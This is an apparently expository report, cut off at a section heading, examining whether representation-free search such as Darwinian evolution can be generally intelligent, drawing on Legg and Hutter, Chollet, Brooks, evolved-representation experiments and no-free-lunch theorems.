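# Can Search Without Representation, Such as Darwinian Evolution, Be Generally Intelligent?

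## The argument that intelligence does not need internal models

General intelligence is the capacity to reach goals across a wide range of tasks and environments. People use internal models to reach many of their goals. For example, a traveller can picture a town she is not in and work out which of two roads would get her to the station sooner before setting off. An internal model, or world model, is a representation of how the world changes, including in response to actions, that its owner can use to predict outcomes. A representation is an internal state that stands in for something else, can be used when that thing is absent, and can be inaccurate. Researchers in artificial intelligence and philosophers of mind disagree about whether general intelligence requires such models or humans just happen to use them.

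Darwinian evolution is the obvious test case. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit many of the differences, and the variants that survive and reproduce best become more common. Over enough generations this process has produced eyes, immune systems and brains, apparently without an internal model of any of them. If evolution is intelligent, it is a counterexample to the claim that every general intelligence needs internal models.

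Bakshi (2026) observes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. With only one case, researchers cannot tell which features every general intelligence must have and which ones humans picked up by accident. Evolution would be a second, very different case.

Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019), in *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*, claim that it is. They compare the usual view of intelligence to Ptolemy's astronomy, with the human mind where the earth used to be, and propose a "Copernican" view in which human ingenuity and evolution are two instances of the same thing. Set out as premises, their argument runs:

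1. Intelligence is the fulfilment of goals. Speed and waste count only if the goal itself mentions them.
2. Evolution fulfils demanding goals.
3. Evolution does so without internal models. Internal models are therefore not necessary for general intelligence.
4. Thought that relies on models works by breaking a problem into parts. Complex and chaotic systems resist this treatment, and evolution is not limited in the same way. Models are therefore one method of reaching goals and not a universal one.

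The source is weak support for such a large claim. Arjonilla and Kobayashi wrote a short technical report for a special interest group of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, and they argue mainly from philosophy and analogy. They consider the failure to see evolution as intelligent the field's most important mistaken assumption, and they cite a growing consensus about evolution's power to develop biological contrivances. But a sceptic can accept that evolution has this power and still deny that it is intelligent.

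They defend premise 1 by arguing that solving a problem and solving it faster than somebody else are different goals. A researcher who times the systems in a benchmark has set them a goal about speed, and a slower system may still be able to solve the problem. Similarly, they argue that avoiding mistakes matters only when the number of attempts is limited.

Arjonilla and Kobayashi support premise 2 with a two-stage theory of free will, in which a person first conceives several alternative futures, with some help from chance, and then chooses among them. They find the same two stages in evolution, where mutation supplies the alternatives and natural selection selects among them. The parallel holds, but it leaves out representation, which is the point in dispute. A person's alternatives are representations of possible futures, and she can reject a bad one after a moment's thought, whereas evolution's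 alternatives are living organisms, and the bad ones die. Both processes generate alternatives and then select among them, but sharing this procedure with a person who has goals does not give evolution goals.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. An eye may be a demanding goal, but *general* intelligence requires achieving a wide range of goals, so premise 2 has to cover breadth as well as difficulty. Premise 4 needs more support than the failure of models. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two nearly identical states have little in common. Even if nobody can predict such a system for long, trial and error may not cope with it any better.

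Arjonilla and Kobayashi call representations "redundant" in general intelligence, but they also write that a general theory "must allow representations but not require them". Their premises support only the second, weaker claim. A single counterexample shows that intelligence can exist without models, but most intelligent systems might still be far worse off without them. Arjonilla and Kobayashi accept that planning and reasoning save effort, which they say matters when a goal allows only one attempt or when a system must extrapolate beyond conditions it has already met.

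### Search and planning

The dispute is largely about two ways of finding out what to do. *Search* means generating candidate solutions and keeping those that score better. *Planning* means using an internal model to work out the consequences of actions and choosing among them on that basis. Either can produce a good *policy*, a rule that maps an agent's past observations and its goal to an action.

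A game from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the difference. In round $k$, a player at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb, for no reward. A player at the top always slides down in the next round, and sliding in round $k$ earns a reward of $2^{-k}$. A player who always takes the larger immediate reward rests forever and earns 1/16 in total, while one who climbs at every opportunity earns 1/3.

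A planner with a model of the slide can predict, before it moves, that climbing leads to the top, that the top leads to a large reward, and that these two rounds together give more reward than two rounds of resting. Legg and Hutter describe a simple agent of this kind, which estimates the next two rewards from its past experience and picks the action with the highest estimated total.

A searcher doesn't need such foresight. She can write out many policies, let each one play the whole game, keep the best scorers, vary them a little and repeat. "Always climb" will beat "always rest" by 1/3 to 1/16, and neither policy needs to contain anything that represents a slide. This example illustrates the argument against internal models. But every losing policy has to play before anyone knows that it loses, so the searcher can't compare policies if the game can happen only once.

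Arjonilla García's master's thesis at Utrecht, *A three-component cognitive theory* (2015), builds a general theory of cognition on trial and error. It divides trial and error into a substrate that holds the information for each attempt, a generator that produces variants, and a selector that chooses among them. In evolution, the genome is the substrate, mutation and recombination are the generator, and natural selection is the selector. He argues that an agent without a model can only keep trying until something succeeds.

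However, his generator supplies "heuristics", rules of thumb that may contain a good deal of information about the world. The same question arises for evolution. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) explains that mutations can change whether an animal's forelimbs and hindlimbs vary together or separately. Past selection can therefore change which variants are available to later selection, and this can make new problems easier to solve. Premise 3 may depend on whether this kind of history counts as a model.

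### Three definitions of general intelligence

Premise 1 defines intelligence as goal fulfilment, and at least two other definitions compete with it. Arjonilla and Kobayashi are wary of any definition because they think defining intelligence destroys its generality, so they commit only to "fulfilment of goals". This definition is attractive because it assumes nothing about mechanism, but it requires someone to specify the goal, and the ranking of intelligent things can change greatly with that choice. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if survival or number of offspring were the measure.

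Their own definition starts in nearly the same place. Intelligence, for them, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then make "a wide range" exact:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, in effect its policy, and $\mu$ is an environment that sends it observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's universal intelligence $\Upsilon$ is the sum of its expected total rewards across all environments in $E$, each weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments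 count more.

On this measure, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Deep Blue excels at chess but is useless in other environments, whereas the crude program can learn simple regularities in almost any environment. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula is a definition rather than a practical test.

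Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence sets no conditions on how an agent works internally, which suits the case against internal models. But the agent that scores highest on their measure, AIXI, uses models to plan. It weighs every environment that fits its experience so far, considers every possible future in each, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is a theoretical agent that no computer could run, and its top score alone does not show that lower-scoring agents must work the same way.

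Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill alone is a poor guide because a designer can make a system reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His measure therefore accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it had, the range of tasks it covers and how hard it is to generalise to them. ARC Prize still uses this definition for its *ARC-AGI Series*, a set of benchmarks that grew out of his paper, and phrases it as "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

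Suppose that two machines must each open a hundred combination locks with four-digit codes. Machine A tries the 10,000 possible codes on every lock until one works, which takes about 500,000 attempts in all. Machine B does the same for three locks, finds that each code is the lock's serial number backwards, and opens the other 97 on the first try, making about 15,000 attempts in all. By the standard of goal fulfilment the machines are equal, because both open all the locks. They could differ by that standard only if the goal changed, say to "open them by noon". Chollet's standard depends on how the machines turn experience into skill, not on whether the locks are open. It ranks B higher because B learned a skill from three locks, while A will be no better at its next lock than it was at its first.

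Legg and Hutter take a position between the two. On their measure, B would outscore A in any environment where rewards shrink or run out while the agent is still learning, as they do on the slide. Time spent computing between moves does not affect the score. They argue that limits on resources are either a fact of life, which a definition need not mention, or an arbitrary handicap, and that a smaller brain would not make a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human.

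Many people disagree and include limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's own survey includes Ray Kurzweil, who counts the optimal use of limited resources as part of intelligence, and Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. One of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's proposal, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept reduces to it. Bakshi combines the two views, defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information" and refining this with Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. These two parts conflict somewhat, since an agent with all the time it needs has little reason to be efficient.

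So premise 1 chooses one of several definitions of intelligence still in use, and the argument depends heavily on that choice. Evolution works through enormous numbers of organisms over very long periods, so a reader who accepts Chollet's efficiency-based definition can reasonably reject the premise.

### Being intelligent and producing intelligence

"Evolution could realise general intelligence" can mean that evolution *is* generally intelligent, as a person is, or that it *produces* generally intelligent things, such as people. Arjonilla and Kobayashi mean the first, which is the bolder claim, and describe evolution as "an intelligent entity". Doya (2019), by contrast, discusses experiments in which rewards evolve in a colony of small robots called Cyber Rodents. Researchers can use such experiments to study what evolution can put into an agent, whether or not they think evolution itself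 is intelligent.

The two claims are easy to confuse because the same facts seem to support both. Chollet warns against a similar confusion between the process of intelligence and the artifacts it produces. A chess program, for example, plays well because intelligent people worked out how to make it do so. By that reasoning, credit for the eye belongs to whatever process made it, which supports those who call evolution intelligent. But a brain is both an artifact of evolution and a process that acquires skills of its own, so we cannot simply credit evolution with what the brain goes on to achieve.

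If evolution is itself generally intelligent and has no internal models, then general intelligence does not need them. This conclusion does not follow if evolution merely produces intelligent things. In that case, its lack of models is relevant to how intelligence can arise, but not to what intelligence must contain. A process without models might produce only minds that have them, as human minds do.

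Each premise can fail separately, so each is tested separately. The next section is about what premise 3 means by a representation and how much behaviour is possible without one, as in Rodney Brooks's robots. The section after that covers how evolution works as a search procedure, which premise 2 depends on, and whether evolution is itself generally intelligent, which also tests premise 1. The report then returns to premise 3 and whether evolution really works without a model. A comparison of planning with trial and error tests how much it matters that premise 1 ignores the resources a search uses, and the theorems on whether every general agent must contain a world model bear on the conclusion that models are unnecessary. Two sections cover premise 4, one on complex systems that nobody can split into parts and one on chaos. Current AI systems that use evolutionary search provide evidence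 of what it can produce, and the final section summarises the results.

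## Representation, and behaviour that does without it

Premise 3 depends on what counts as a representation. If any state that varies with the world counts, then thermostats and almost everything else have representations. Most animals have none if only sentence-like mental states count, and it is then unsurprising that evolution has none either.

The working definition, an internal state that can stand in for an absent thing and be wrong about it, requires much more than correlation but less than a predictive model. The depth of a puddle correlates with last night's rain, but nothing in the puddle uses that correlation. Stored information can also fail to meet the definition. A tree's rings record wet and dry years long after the rain has gone, but the tree does not grow differently because of what they record. A botanist who dates a drought by the rings does use them, so they can be a representation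 for her without being one for the tree. Someone who remembers that the spare key is under the flowerpot has a representation, but not a predictive model, because the memory contains no information about how the world changes.

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip's shape correlates with the temperature and controls the heating, but only while that temperature is acting on it. If someone carries the thermostat into a warmer room, the strip bends to match that room and keeps no trace of the first. The dial stays at 20 degrees while the room is at 15, which makes it a better candidate for a representation, but it sets a target and doesn't describe the room, so it can't be wrong about the room's temperature.

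When a magnet in a hiker's pocket pulls her compass needle away from north, the needle still lines up with the magnetic field around it. The hiker makes the mistake, by taking that field for the earth's. After she puts the compass away, she still has a belief about where north is. That belief is a representation, because it guides her when she can't see the needle and can lead her the wrong way.

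A remembered route also counts as a representation. Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin, in *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, give the example of rats in a tank of cloudy water with a platform below the surface. A rat new to the tank swims about until it finds the platform, but when experimenters return it to the starting point, it swims straight there. It can't see the platform, so something in the rat must stand in for the platform's position. If the experimenters moved the platform, the rat would head for the wrong place. However, a remembered route need not be a model. A driver who has memorised "left, left, right" can reach the station, but she can't work out from those directions where she would end up if she turned right first.

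### Brooks's robots

Artificial intelligence researchers in the 1980s mostly assumed that a robot should build an internal description of its surroundings, use it to plan, and then act. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the description was a mistake. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes a control system divided into activities, each with its own path from sensors to motors, that all run at once. Researchers call this design the subsumption architecture because the activities form layers, and a higher layer can override those below it while they keep running.

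Allen, the first of these robots, had three layers:

1. The lowest layer prevented collisions. Sonar measured the distance to nearby objects, and the layer stopped the motors if something was dead ahead. Otherwise it steered Allen away from the objects, as if each of them were pushing on the robot.
2. The middle layer made Allen wander. It chose a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and the collision layer bent the path around anything in the way.
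3. The top layer made Allen explore. It picked out a distant place, overrode the wandering, and corrected for the detours that the collision layer caused.

Brooks's group built several such robots, which wandered about, avoided obstacles and followed walls in ordinary offices without supervision. The group designed one, Herbert, to find drink cans on people's desks and carry them back to a known place. The layers of such a robot hardly need to communicate. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, describes how a can collector's hand might take over as soon as the sensors register a streak of red and the scene stops moving past. No other part of the robot has to signal that there is a can.

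In this sense, the world can serve as its own model. A robot that can measure its distance to the wall by sonar whenever it needs to has little use for a stored map, which goes out of date when somebody moves a chair.

Many critics took Brooks's title to mean that his robots had no representations at all. Brooks objected, and Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his later explanation that he had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals, but that a robot could still have "partial models of the world". Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, concludes that the distinctive part of Brooks's proposal is its rejection of central control, and that his systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI. Kirsh argues similarly that the robots are full of wires whose signals vary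 with features such as edges and obstacles, so if covariation is enough for representation, Brooks needs representations too.

Under the stricter definition, only Allen's top layer uses a representation. The sonar readings fail the definition for the same reason as the thermostat's strip. The random heading is an internal state stored for ten seconds, but it isn't about anything. The top layer, which pursues the most distant goal, has to keep some record of how far Allen has strayed so that it can correct for a detour. The sonar doesn't show that distance, and a slipping wheel could make the record wrong, so the record counts as a small representation. Allen is therefore good evidence that a robot can get around an office without a central model, but weak evidence that it can do so without any representations.

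### Tasks that perception cannot settle

Kirsh reads Brooks as claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he partly agrees. A jigsaw puzzle, for instance, demands careful looking but little thought. A piece either fits or does not, and a correct placement never ruins a later one, so a player with a well-trained eye has no need to look ahead. Kirsh thinks behaviour without concepts succeeds in situations like this, where enough cues are in view and no move has irreversibly bad effects later.

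Many tasks are not like this. Kirsh lists five kinds:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one often has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as a future danger;
- understanding a situation from no particular viewpoint, as when a cook follows a new recipe;
- solving problems, such as how to make room in a refrigerator for a new pot;
- creative activities that no stimulus prompts, including much of language.

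Making tea for guests involves several of these. Pouring and stirring may need only perception and practised movement, but the host must first work out how many cups to bring and whether the stack will stay upright on the way to the parlour.

Learning is a further difficulty for behaviour without representation. A controller that grasps drink cans by their red streak and shiny round surface will not work on a coffee cup. Kirsh argues that a learner needs a more abstract description, in which cans and cups are alike, to recognise that the old skill applies to the cup.

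Kirsh argues mainly for the need for concepts, which are more demanding than representations. On his account, an agent with the concept *red* can combine it with other concepts, and so can think that an apple, or some paint, might be red. A rat could remember a platform without being able to do this. His examples may therefore show that people need concepts without showing that simpler animals do.

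Brooks answered that acting in the real world leaves little time to search memory and reason about the results, and that an agent can often use the world itself in place of memory. Kirsh concedes that animals can tell by scent whether they have already visited a spot, but he replies that people choose words from memory in a fraction of a second, so using concepts can't always be slow. He doesn't prove that no arrangement of reflexes could make tea, and several of his arguments rest on its being "hard to see how" one would. But the remaining 3% matters a great deal for *general* intelligence, because an agent that can't plan ahead, take advice or adapt old skills to new objects doesn't reach goals across a wide range of tasks, even if it manages everything else.

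Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, called the difficult cases "representation-hungry" problems, a term still in use. These problems involve things that are absent, merely possible or abstract. A robot that follows a wall is in constant contact with it. But a robot that must fetch everything past its expiry date may find no shared colour, shape or smell to detect, since the items could include both a carton of milk and a box of pills. Clark and Toribio judged that sceptics about representation had claimed more than their evidence supported, because their successes came from tasks that were not representation-hungry. They still thought the sceptics' challenge valuable, because it drew attention to the many degrees and types of representation on a continuum between none and a full inner description of the world.

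Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, deny that such cases can settle whether cognition requires representations. They argue that whether thinking about absent or abstract things requires representations depends on whether more basic forms of cognition do. If a sceptic can explain how an animal responds to what is in front of it without appealing to inner content, she may be able to explain responses to absent things in the same way. It would therefore beg the question to assume that responding to something absent requires an inner substitute for it.

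Degenaar and Myin are right that responding to something absent is not enough to show that an agent represents it, because the world may hold a trace of the absent thing, such as the scent an animal follows. But if two situations look identical to an agent's sensors, nothing outside it offers a clue, and it still reliably acts differently in each, then its internal state must differ between the two. Degenaar and Myin can accept this and deny that the difference has *content*, meaning that it is true or false of the world. The working definition requires that a representation can be wrong, and a state seems to meet that requirement if it can lead the agent to act as if it were in the other situation.

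Some roboticists who sympathise with Brooks agree that much sensing and moving needs no representations of the traditional kind, but doubt that robots can progress to language and other higher cognition without them. They propose that a population of robots play evolutionary language games, in which each robot develops representations that suit its own needs and the group's emerging conventions. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend an enactive view of the mind as skilled engagement with the world, accept that representational content arrives with language and shared practices, and deny it only to more basic minds. Their position is a serious one for worms and perhaps for rats, but it offers little support to anyone who thinks that an intelligence as general as ours could do without representations.

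### Memory in a simulated worm

Mandik and his co-authors answer the sceptics with the kind of example the sceptics favour, some of the simplest behaviour that anyone would call intelligent. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm, finds food by moving towards higher concentrations of a chemical. An animal with two sensors far enough apart could compare their readings and turn towards the stronger signal. The worm's sensors are too close together for this, so in effect it has only one, and a single reading can't show which way the concentration rises. Mandik and colleagues compare the worm to a person in thick fog, who can tell how dense the fog is around her but not which way it gets thinner. She has to walk on and compare the fog around her with the fog she remembers.

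They tested the idea by evolving simulated worms. They fixed the bodies and wiring by hand and let mutation change only the strengths of the connections. Worms that travelled further in their lifetimes had higher fitness, and food extended a worm's life. One type of worm had a sensor and a steering network with feedback connections, which could keep earlier signals circulating. A second type had the feedback but no sensor, and a third had the sensor but no feedback. After 240 million steps of simulation, with four populations of each type, only the worms with both were finding food by following the chemical. Those with a sensor but no feedback did no better than those without a sensor.

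Mandik and colleagues conclude that the feedback carries a memory of the past concentration, and that any explanation of the worm's success must include this representation. Their definition of representation is looser than the working definition. They hold that a neural state represents something if it carries information about it and if the relations among neural states mirror those among the things represented, as when higher activity goes with higher concentration. By this definition, the sensor's current reading is also a representation. The working definition excludes the reading but includes the memory, which made the difference in the experiment.

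A sceptic about representation can describe the same worm with equations. Thomas Ferrée and Shawn Lockery had already derived, from a five-neuron model, a rule that makes the worm's turning rate depend on the concentration and how fast it is changing. Simulated worms found the peak concentration when they followed this rule, but went in circles when the rule included only the current concentration. Mandik and colleagues object that such a rule describes what the network computes but doesn't explain how.

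The dynamical approach treats an agent and its surroundings as one system changing over time. Its defenders think that equations for this system can explain behaviour without representations. Tim van Gelder's favourite example was the centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which rise as it speeds up and close the steam valve. The arms and the engine continuously affect each other, and we can explain this without calling the angle of the arms a representation of the speed. Van Gelder seems right about the governor, which fails the working definition in the same way as the thermostat. But the worm must respond to a concentration that is no longer there, so the equations for its network need a term through which the past affects the present, even if none of their terms is labelled "memory".

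### Representations that evolved

In one experiment from the dynamical approach, Randall Beer evolved simulated agents that could tell circles from diamonds as the shapes fell straight towards them. An agent could do this without memory because its network settled into a different pattern of activity for each shape, and that pattern could directly drive the agent to stay or move away. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, changed the task so that this solution no longer worked, then measured whether representations evolved.

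Their agent sits on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. A block two or four squares wide falls diagonally, and the agent can move one square left or right at each step. It must catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. It has four sensors that point straight up, with a blind gap two squares wide in the middle. Of the eight sensor patterns that can occur, only three identify the block's size, and no single pattern shows which way the block is moving. The agent has to compare what it senses at two or more moments, so it needs memory.

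To measure representation, Marstaller and colleagues asked how much an agent's internal states reveal about the world beyond what its sensors already show. One can write their measure as

$$R = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M)$$

Here $E$ is the state of the environment, $S$ the state of the sensors and $M$ the agent's internal state. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the environment that remains given the sensor readings, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the internal state as well. Suppose the current reading leaves a block equally likely to be large or small, which is one bit of uncertainty. An internal state that always matches the block's size gives $R = 1$. One that matches it nine times in ten gives about 0.53, and one that only copies the sensors gives 0. A camera's internal states also score 0, because its sensors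 fully determine them.

Marstaller and colleagues described the environment with four binary facts: whether the block was above any sensor, which side of the agent it was on, whether it was wide or narrow, and which way it was moving. They then evolved two kinds of network, artificial neural networks and networks of logic gates that they call Markov brains. Each network had four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal nodes. Mutations could change the wiring of either kind, as well as what its connections or gates did. Each generation had 100 agents. Every agent faced all 80 combinations of the block's starting position, size and direction, and agents with higher scores tended to leave more copies. The researchers ran evolution for 10,000 generations, 200 times for each kind of network, and traced the ancestry of the best final agent in each run.

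Average fitness and average $R$ rose together in both kinds of network, and rose further in the Markov brains. In 18 of the 200 runs, Markov brains got all 80 trials right. The best neural networks got 77, and were still improving when the runs ended. As the Markov brains evolved, their movements became less predictable from their current sensor readings, which suggests that internal states had taken over some of the control. In both kinds of network, internal states carried more information about where things had been two steps earlier than at any other time. An agent needs about two steps to tell which way a block is moving.

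When Marstaller and colleagues compared the 200 runs at the end, the link between $R$ and fitness was less consistent. The correlation was 0.55 among Markov brains but −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, among neural networks. They suggest that memories were hard to form in their neural networks because each unit could compute only one simple kind of function. In an earlier experiment with fixed wiring, $R$ had stayed roughly constant even as fitness rose. So selection for performance does not raise $R$ in every kind of network, and a network can improve for a while without a rise in $R$. Also, the information that $R$ measures in a network's internal state could in principle go unused.

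Later work suggests that representation is useful. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, rewarded agents for high $R$ as well as for catching the right blocks. Over 800 runs, these agents became better at the task than agents rewarded for the task alone. They also performed about as well when they had far fewer examples to evolve on. Because Kirkpatrick rewarded representation directly, the experiment can't show that representations would have appeared without that reward.

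In the original experiment, Marstaller and colleagues chose the task and gave the agents internal nodes that could hold a memory, but selection depended only on the blocks caught and avoided, and the mutations were random. Blind selection produced agents with the capacity to represent because the task required it. Each agent forms its representation of a particular block while that block is falling. Whether the agents' genomes also represent anything is a separate question, which bears on whether evolution itself works without a model. Arjonilla and Kobayashi's word "redundant" is clearly wrong for the agents, because none could have solved this task by reacting to its current sensor readings alone.

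## Darwinian evolution as a search procedure

The researchers who evolved the block-catching agents chose the task, scored every agent and decided how many copies each would leave. Premise 2 is that evolution fulfils demanding goals even though nobody does these jobs in nature. How impressive that is depends on how the search works and the resources it uses.

Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and Evolutionary Approaches to Brain Function*, hold that anything that evolves in Darwin's sense must multiply, pass on its features, and vary. Given such things, the procedure is short:

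1. The members of a population reproduce.
2. Copying errors (mutation) and, in sexual species, the reshuffling of the parents' genes (recombination) make the offspring differ from their parents and from each other.
3. Some of these differences affect how many offspring an organism leaves.
4. The offspring become the next population, and the cycle repeats.

Darwinian evolution selects among existing candidates and also produces new ones as offspring, so the search can reach genotypes that no member of the first population had. Someone who turns a radio dial until she likes the music is only selecting, because every station she can find was already broadcasting.

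The philosopher Daniel Dennett concluded that natural selection is an algorithm. Fernando and colleagues quote the biologist John Maynard Smith's summary of what Dennett meant: the procedure's logic matters rather than its material, it delivers its result every time, and each step is so simple that a cogwheel could carry it out. The simplicity of the steps interests opponents of internal models because none of the four steps above involves a prediction.

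### What "blind" means

Variation is blind when it is produced without regard to which change would help. It need not be random in every respect. Some stretches of DNA mutate much more often than others, some chemical changes are more common than others, and bacteria under stress can make more copying errors. Blind variation can be biased in the way a loaded die is, which may land on four more often than it should but doesn't land on six more often when the player needs a six.

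In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria become resistant to a virus because of contact with it or through chance mutations beforehand. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposed each one to a virus that kills them. If contact caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the number of survivors would not differ much between cultures. But if resistance arose by chance while the cultures were growing, a mutant that appeared early would have many descendants by the time of exposure, and a few cultures would have far more survivors than the rest. Luria and Delbrück found the second pattern, which showed that the resistance mutations had arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

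### One parent and one child

The simplest evolutionary algorithm has a population of one. Theorists call it the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, and it works on a string of $n$ bits:

1. Start with a random string.
2. Make a copy, flipping each bit with probability $1/n$.
3. Keep the copy if its fitness is at least as high as the original's. Otherwise keep the original.
4. Return to step 2.

Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, explain that researchers usually measure how long such a search takes by counting fitness evaluations, because these tend to take up most of the time. In natural evolution, each organism's life counts as one evaluation.

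Suppose that the string has 100 bits and that its fitness is the number of bits that match some target. A random string starts with about 50 bits right. If $s$ bits are wrong, one way to improve is to flip exactly one of them and nothing else, which happens with probability

$$\frac{s}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \;\ge\; \frac{s}{en}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore at most $en/s$ evaluations. With 50 bits wrong this is about five evaluations, and with one bit wrong it is about 270. Adding up the waits for every value of $s$ gives a total of roughly $en \ln n$, which is about 1,250 evaluations for 100 bits. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* reaches the same order of growth, $n \log n$, by a short proof (2024) from the average progress per step. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*,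 derived a more exact formula, which gives about 1,070. It is lower because the search starts with half the bits right and sometimes corrects several at once.

Now suppose that only the fully correct string has any fitness. A string with 99 correct bits scores zero, just like one with none, so the algorithm wanders until it hits the target. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) cites a proof that this takes about $1.58 \times 2^n$ evaluations on average for $n$ bits. For 100 bits, that is about $2 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that tested a billion strings per second would need about 64 trillion years.

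A better algorithm would hardly help. The best possible method for this problem, given in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), is to try strings in random order without repeating any. On average it finds the target after checking half of them, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$ strings. As *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out, this means that no method that learns about the problem only from the scores can solve it quickly.

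The landscape can also mislead the search. Suppose that each correct bit *lowers* fitness, except that the fully correct string has the highest fitness of all. The algorithm then climbs to the string in which every bit is wrong, and from there it can succeed only by flipping all 100 bits at once. The probability of this is $10^{-200}$ per attempt, far lower than the probability of guessing the correct string at random.

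All three cases have the same algorithm, $2^{100}$ possible strings and exactly one best string. They differ only in the fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness value to every possible genotype and places similar genotypes next to each other. In the first case the landscape is a single smooth hill, and evolution is quick because every small step toward the best string raises fitness. People who think evolution can find anything given enough time are assuming this landscape, while those who multiply together the improbabilities of an eye's parts to show that it could not have evolved are assuming the second.

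### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, turned this dependence on the landscape into a general result. They proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when we average over every possible problem. The theorem for problems that don't change over time has these assumptions:

- There are finitely many candidate solutions and finitely many possible scores.
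- The algorithm learns about the problem only from the scores of candidates it has already tried.
- It never tries the same candidate twice, or repeats don't count.
- Performance depends only on the scores it finds, and not, for example, on computing time.
- Every possible assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely.

In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, for any two algorithms $a$ and $b$,

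$$\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k, c(Y(f,m,a))\big) = \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \delta\big(k, c(Y(f,m,b))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all possible problems, $Y(f,m,a)$ is the list of scores that algorithm $a$ finds in its first $m$ trials on problem $f$, and $c$ turns this list into a measure of performance. The symbol $\delta$ equals 1 if its two arguments are the same and 0 otherwise, so each side of the equation counts the problems on which an algorithm achieves performance $k$, and the two counts are equal for every $k$.

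A small example shows why. There are four strings of two bits, and if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible landscapes. Suppose a search has tried 00, 01 and 10 and found scores of 0, 1 and 1. Two of the 16 landscapes fit these scores, and the string 11 scores 0 in one of them and 1 in the other. The same is true whatever scores the search finds. The scores already found therefore give no information about the next string's score, so averaged over all 16 landscapes, no rule for choosing the next string is better than another, and climbing towards higher scores does no better than climbing away from them.

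The result depends mostly on the assumption that every landscape is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint explain that it also holds for a smaller set of equally likely landscapes, but only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another landscape in the set. The landscapes with a single successful string meet this condition, because moving the one high score gives another landscape with a single successful string. Smooth hills don't, because shuffling the scores destroys the hill. Closed sets are rare, and in the two-bit example only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of landscapes qualify.

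A set of landscapes also fails to be closed if no step between neighbours can cover the full range of scores, or if every landscape has fewer separate peaks than the maximum possible. The first condition is doubtful for living things, because a single lethal mutation can take an organism from high fitness to none. The second is very weak, and biological landscapes probably meet it. The theorem also depends on the space being finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem has no counterpart for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases.

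This doesn't establish that evolution is a good search. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the equal weighting was a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world, but also that unequal weights don't by themselves favour any particular algorithm. How well a search performs depends on how closely it matches the problems it is applied to. One possible assumption is that simpler problems are more probable, much as Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight in their measure of intelligence. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that, under this assumption, some algorithms do better than others on average.

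The theorems apply equally to any method that learns only from scores, though they are sometimes used against evolution in particular. They rule out a search that is better than others across all conceivable landscapes. Premise 2 therefore has to be a claim about the landscapes that organisms actually face, and testing it requires experiments.

### Citrate and *E. coli*

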